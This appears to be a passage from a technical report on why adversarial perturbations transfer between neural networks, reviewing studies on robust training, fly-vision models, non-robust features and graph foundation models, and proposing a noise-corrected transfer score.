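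These reversals show that transfer depends on the particular pair of networks, but they can occur without matching features. Springer and colleagues count two networks' features as overlapping if the same input patterns affect both, which is a weaker claim than saying the networks share neurons or feature directions. Robust training may produce this kind of overlap by suppressing responses to fine patterns that photographs barely contain. Standard networks can differ greatly in those responses without affecting their ordinary accuracy. Once the responses are gone, the networks have fewer ways to differ, and an attacker has to use the broader patterns that remain. This would explain why the largest gains appear on inverted images and attacks, while CKA on ordinary photographs sometimes hardly changes.

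This account is still incomplete, because equally robust networks don't always share their invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES and MART, two variants with different training objectives. The three networks had similar accuracy and robustness, but the STIR scores between them were mostly around 0.5, and only the networks trained with ordinary adversarial training and TRADES agreed more closely. Two networks that both used ordinary adversarial training scored above 0.9, so the training objective must influence what a network ignores as well as how robust it is.

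Agreement between networks trained in the same way also has limits. In a harder version of the test, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the source represented like the originals but the target represented as differently as possible. STIR fell to 0.08 to 0.10 for the robust pair, almost as low as the 0.06 to 0.09 for the standard pair. Robust networks agree on most images found by a search that doesn't target disagreement, but a search that does can still find images that one network represents like the originals and the other doesn't.

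## How can a test separate shared features from shared fragility?

An attack computed on network A can disturb network B for reasons that have little to do with shared features, and it can fail even when the networks share many features. The table lists three such reasons for success and three for failure, each with a control that would detect it.

| Result | Explanation | Control | Sign that the explanation is right |
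|---|---|---|---|
| Success | B is fragile | Disturb B with random noise of the same size and with attacks from unrelated networks | They disturb B about as much as A's attack does |
| Success | The pattern disrupts any network | Try the attack on untrained networks, and a hand-made pattern on B | Untrained networks also fail, or the hand-made pattern works as well |
| Success | The common training data contain fragile patterns that predict the label | Replace B with a network trained on other data | Transfer falls sharply |
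| Failure | The attack fits A too closely | Compute it on several networks, then try it on B | Transfer improves |
| Failure | The budget is too small | Repeat the test with larger budgets | Transfer rises while noise of the same size still has little effect |
| Failure | B's preprocessing removes the perturbation | Compare the clean and altered inputs after B's preprocessing | Little of the difference is left |

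### Fragile targets and patterns that disrupt any network

A network can be fragile even when its task is easy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a ResNet18 to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a linear classifier can solve this task even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. The ResNet18 was also robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had fitted the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to fool it on almost every test image. If network B is this easy to fool, its failure under an attack built on network A is weak evidence that the two have anything in common.

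Random noise is the simplest baseline, but a network can withstand noise and still fail under many structured patterns. In *FlyHack* (October 2026), Dhawan therefore used both random noise and a hand-made pattern. The study examines flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of the real neurons. Its developers trained 50 versions to estimate motion in video. Dhawan compared flyvis with ordinary convolutional networks trained for the same task, and attacked both by slightly altering a film of moving stripes. An attack succeeded if the network's estimate of the direction was wrong by more than 90 degrees.

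For each network, Dhawan searched for the smallest budget at which the attack worked. Random noise of that size never reversed the direction in 660 attempts. Stripes moving the opposite way did reverse it. They needed about twice the budget of the computed attack for flyvis and the larger convolutional networks, and usually about four times for the smallest. Making such stripes requires no source network, and any network that measures motion should respond to them. Dhawan suggests that the computed attacks work similarly, by adding opposite motion where the network is most sensitive. Transfer between two of these networks might therefore show only that both measure motion, which was already clear from their training.

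### How scaling can reverse a comparison

Dhawan then tried the attacks on other networks, at two contrasts and in two directions of motion. In one version of the test, each attack had the smallest budget that worked on its source. In the other, every attack had a budget of 0.32 times the contrast. The table gives the share of attacks that transferred.

| Source and target | Budget scaled to the source | Fixed budget |
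|---|---|---|
| flyvis to flyvis | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Convolutional to convolutional, same size | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Convolutional to convolutional, other size | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| flyvis to convolutional | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional to flyvis | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Attacks seemed to transfer less readily between flyvis models than between convolutional networks of the same size when the attack budget was scaled to the source network, but more readily when the budget was fixed.

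Scaling the budget to the source network lowers the highest transfer rate a family can reach. Suppose all flyvis models had the same weakness but needed slightly different budgets. An attack with the smallest budget that works on model A would work on model B only if B needed no more than A. In every pair, transfer would succeed in one direction and fail in the other, so the rate would be about 50% despite the shared weakness. A fixed budget avoids this problem but favours networks that are easy to reverse. The budget of 0.32 was about 1.4 times what a typical flyvis model needed and about 2.5 times what the smallest convolutional network needed.

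The evidence for the reversal is also thin. Dhawan tested only two convolutional networks of each size, which gives six ordered pairs and 24 outcomes over the four conditions. The rates of 0.29 and 0.50 are 7 and 12 successes out of 24. The first rate would have matched the one for flyvis with three or four fewer successes, and the second with about three more. Dhawan treats these rates as purely descriptive and finds no consistent ordering of the two families.

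Comparing transfer within families with transfer between them uses more of the data. With the two families weighted equally, the average transfer rates calculated from Dhawan's results are 0.21 within families and 0.11 between them when the budget depends on the source, and 0.53 and 0.35 when it is fixed. Each family appears equally often as source and target in both averages, so differences between the families in attack strength or fragility should largely cancel. Unlike the original comparison, this one gives the same order under both scalings. The opposite stripes typically needed a budget of about half the contrast, so they don't easily explain the fixed-budget rates either. But the convolutional results come from only six networks, and when Dhawan grouped the networks by how attacks transferred between them, the groups didn't match the families. All the networks also trained on the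 same animated film, so the attacks that transferred may have exploited patterns in the film.

### Predictive patterns in the training data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute much of the transfer of attacks between networks to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network has a unit or direction for it. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation with a small change to the input. For example, a texture too faint for people to see might be more common in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using this texture. If two networks both learn to use it, an attack that alters it can fool both.

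Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Take a training image of a dog and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until a standard network labels it "cat".
3. Change its label to "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person. Do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

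On CIFAR-10, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy when the researchers chose each new class at random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. It reached 43.7% when they gave every image of a class the same new label. The second version is more demanding because if dog images were relabeled as cats, for example, a network that learned the visible shapes would classify real dogs as cats. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also helps to identify ordinary cats.

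To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often when the architectures were trained normally. This is what the theory predicts, but five architectures is a small sample, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could increase both the learning and the transfer.

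*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) narrowed the claim by showing that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. In the version with random labels, these traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. The version with fixed labels is less open to this objection, since the robust features of the original image indicate the wrong class.

Nakkiran also showed that some attacks exploit no such patterns. The method looks for a change that makes the source network output a chosen wrong class while ten other networks still output the right one. On CIFAR-10, these attacks fooled the source network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. PGD attacks fooled the source 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new attacks, the resulting network labelled 2.5% of ordinary images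 correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

A network can evidently have weaknesses of its own as well as ones it shares with others. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result strengthens their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from attacks that didn't transfer. The two findings are consistent, but Nakkiran's method avoids any change that affects the other ten networks, so it would probably reduce both transfer and learning even if the networks' common response had some cause other than predictive patterns in the data.

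The training objective also matters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of images that kept mainly the features used by a standard classifier (the non-robust set) and another that kept mainly those used by a robust classifier (the robust set). They then trained new networks on each set, using supervised training and methods that need no labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the non-robust set preserved 65% of the usual accuracy under supervised training but only 14% with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The robust set preserved 88% and 86%, respectively. Attacks also hardly transferred between networks trained with different objectives, so shared training data alone are not enough to make attacks transfer.

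Attacks from slightly robust networks transfer well, so non-robust features can't fully explain transfer either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. Stevinson and colleagues question whether robustness is a property of the data. In their account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the decision. But the training data shaped these overlaps in their toy networks, so shared training data could still be the underlying cause.

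The data account only partly conflicts with the claim that networks share features. If the account is right, successful transfer shows that both networks respond to the same pattern in the input, although a network trained on other data might never learn that pattern.

### When an attack fails to transfer

A failed attack doesn't necessarily mean that two networks differ, since an attack can fail to carry over to new data even within one network. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, July 2026) provides an example. A graph here is a set of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. A graph foundation model handles many kinds of graph by converting them all into one shared representation. Kumar and Mishra computed a single vector on Cora, a citation graph, and added it unchanged to the representations of items in other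 graphs. This is an activation perturbation, but the same model processed every graph, so the coordinates always matched.

A model called ZeroG lost 72% of its accuracy on Citeseer, another citation graph, and a model called OFA lost 43% on PubMed, also a citation graph. Random vectors caused a loss of about 3%. But on a graph from the social network Reddit, ZeroG lost only 5%, no more than with a random vector. An attack computed directly on the Reddit graph removed all of ZeroG's accuracy, so the model was still vulnerable there, although that attack may have had more freedom than a single shared vector.

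The division between families of data is not clean. ZeroG lost only 1% on PubMed, even though PubMed is also a citation graph. The Citeseer result may also be less impressive than it looks, because accuracy there in a related test was only 27% before any attack, which Kumar and Mishra describe as chance level.

That related test shows that overfitting and a small budget can hide transfer. With the larger budget, an unrestricted vector removed 76% of the accuracy on Cora but only 6% on PubMed, about the same as a random vector. Restricting the vector to the 16 main directions of the shared representation reduced the damage on Cora to 51% but increased it on PubMed to 22%. With half the budget, the restricted vector removed only 8% on PubMed. Someone who tried only the unrestricted vector or only the smaller budget could easily have concluded that nothing transfers.

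Preprocessing can cancel a perturbation completely. Suppose an attacker adds the same vector v to every item's representation zᵢ, and the model then subtracts the mean representation z̄. The result is

(zᵢ + v) − (z̄ + v) = zᵢ − z̄,

which no longer depends on v. Kumar and Mishra say that ZeroG standardises its representations in this way and OFA doesn't, and that this makes ZeroG harder to attack. ZeroG's large loss on Citeseer fits poorly with this explanation, so the cancellation may not have been complete. Image classifiers raise a similar problem when they resize their inputs, because resizing can blur a fine perturbation.

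The study also found that a model called OpenGraph was unusually fragile. It collapsed when a directed perturbation reached 12% of the length of its representation, whereas plain graph networks collapsed at 48% to 70%. Simple classifiers trained on OpenGraph's representation were at least as fragile as the original classifier, so the weakness lay in the representation. A transferred attack that changes OpenGraph's output may therefore be weak evidence of shared features, since an attack built on OpenGraph itself needs only a small perturbation.

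### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is original to this report and untested. It measures how far A's attack moves each layer of B, subtracts the effect of noise, and scales the result by the effect of an attack on B itself.

1. Choose the attack, the layer to attack in A and the budgets using a separate group of networks. Then fix these choices and use images on which neither A nor B trained.
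2. Compute a perturbation δ on A for each image x. At every layer of B, measure the displacement ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖, where f is B's representation at that layer, and average it over the images.
3. Repeat the measurement with noise of equal norm. Reversing the sign of each pixel's change at random gives noise with the same size as the attack under any of the usual norms.
4. Attack each layer of B directly, with the same objective, budget and number of steps, and measure the displacement there.
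5. Calculate the score for each layer:

(A's attack − noise) / (B's own attack − noise).

Suppose that, at one layer, A's attack produces a displacement of 0.42, noise produces 0.30 and B's own attack produces 0.90. These values are invented. The score is

(0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20.

After subtracting the effect of noise from both, A's attack therefore has 20% of the effect of B's own attack. Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 0.47, and the transfer would look more than twice as strong. A score of 0 means the attack did no better than noise, and a negative score means it did worse. If noise moves B almost as far as B's own attack does, the denominator is close to zero and the score is too unstable to use.

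The exact number depends on the form of the correction. Subtracting squared displacements instead would give (0.1764 − 0.09) / (0.81 − 0.09), or 0.12. Neither form is obviously right for a non-linear network, so the researcher should choose one before seeing the results and use it for every pair.

The three pairs of small linear networks used earlier to compare CKA with attacks can also be used to check this score. The pair with different strongest axes scores about 0 and the pair with one shared axis scores 1, as expected. But the pair with identical functions scores about −1.7, because A's attack follows a direction that B represents only weakly and then amplifies. A low score therefore can't rule out shared features, so the researcher should also record how much B's output changes. Measuring the cosine between the shifts that A's attack and B's own attack cause in B would also help, because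 it would show whether the attacks move B in similar directions.

Testing the attack on an untrained copy of B shows how much of the score comes from the architecture. If the copy also scores 0.20, B's score is no evidence that B's learned features matter. Computing the attack on an untrained copy of A instead tests whether A's learned features matter.

Training more copies of B on different data would test the account of Ilyas and colleagues. New photographs from the same collection aren't enough, since attacks transferred readily between Inkawhich's networks even though they shared no training images. The data should come from a different collection, and some copies should also have a different training objective. If the score falls only when the data change, the attack probably depends on patterns specific to the original data.

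The protocol also needs a pair of networks that should fail the test. Tramèr and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate parts of the input, so an attack designed for one should not affect the other. A researcher could build such a pair by showing network A only the left half of each image and network B only the right half. Neither A's attack nor the sign-reversed noise would change B's half, so the score would be 0.

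The researcher should compute the final scores on held-out networks. Nakka and Alahi did something similar when they chose channels by their success on one network and tested them on others. The held-out networks should differ enough for the scores to vary, unlike the nearly constant success rates of several attacks in Klause and Bunzel's study. When estimating uncertainty, the researcher should treat each pair of networks, rather than each image, as one observation. Ten thousand images can give a precise score for one pair, but they don't show whether another pair would score the same.
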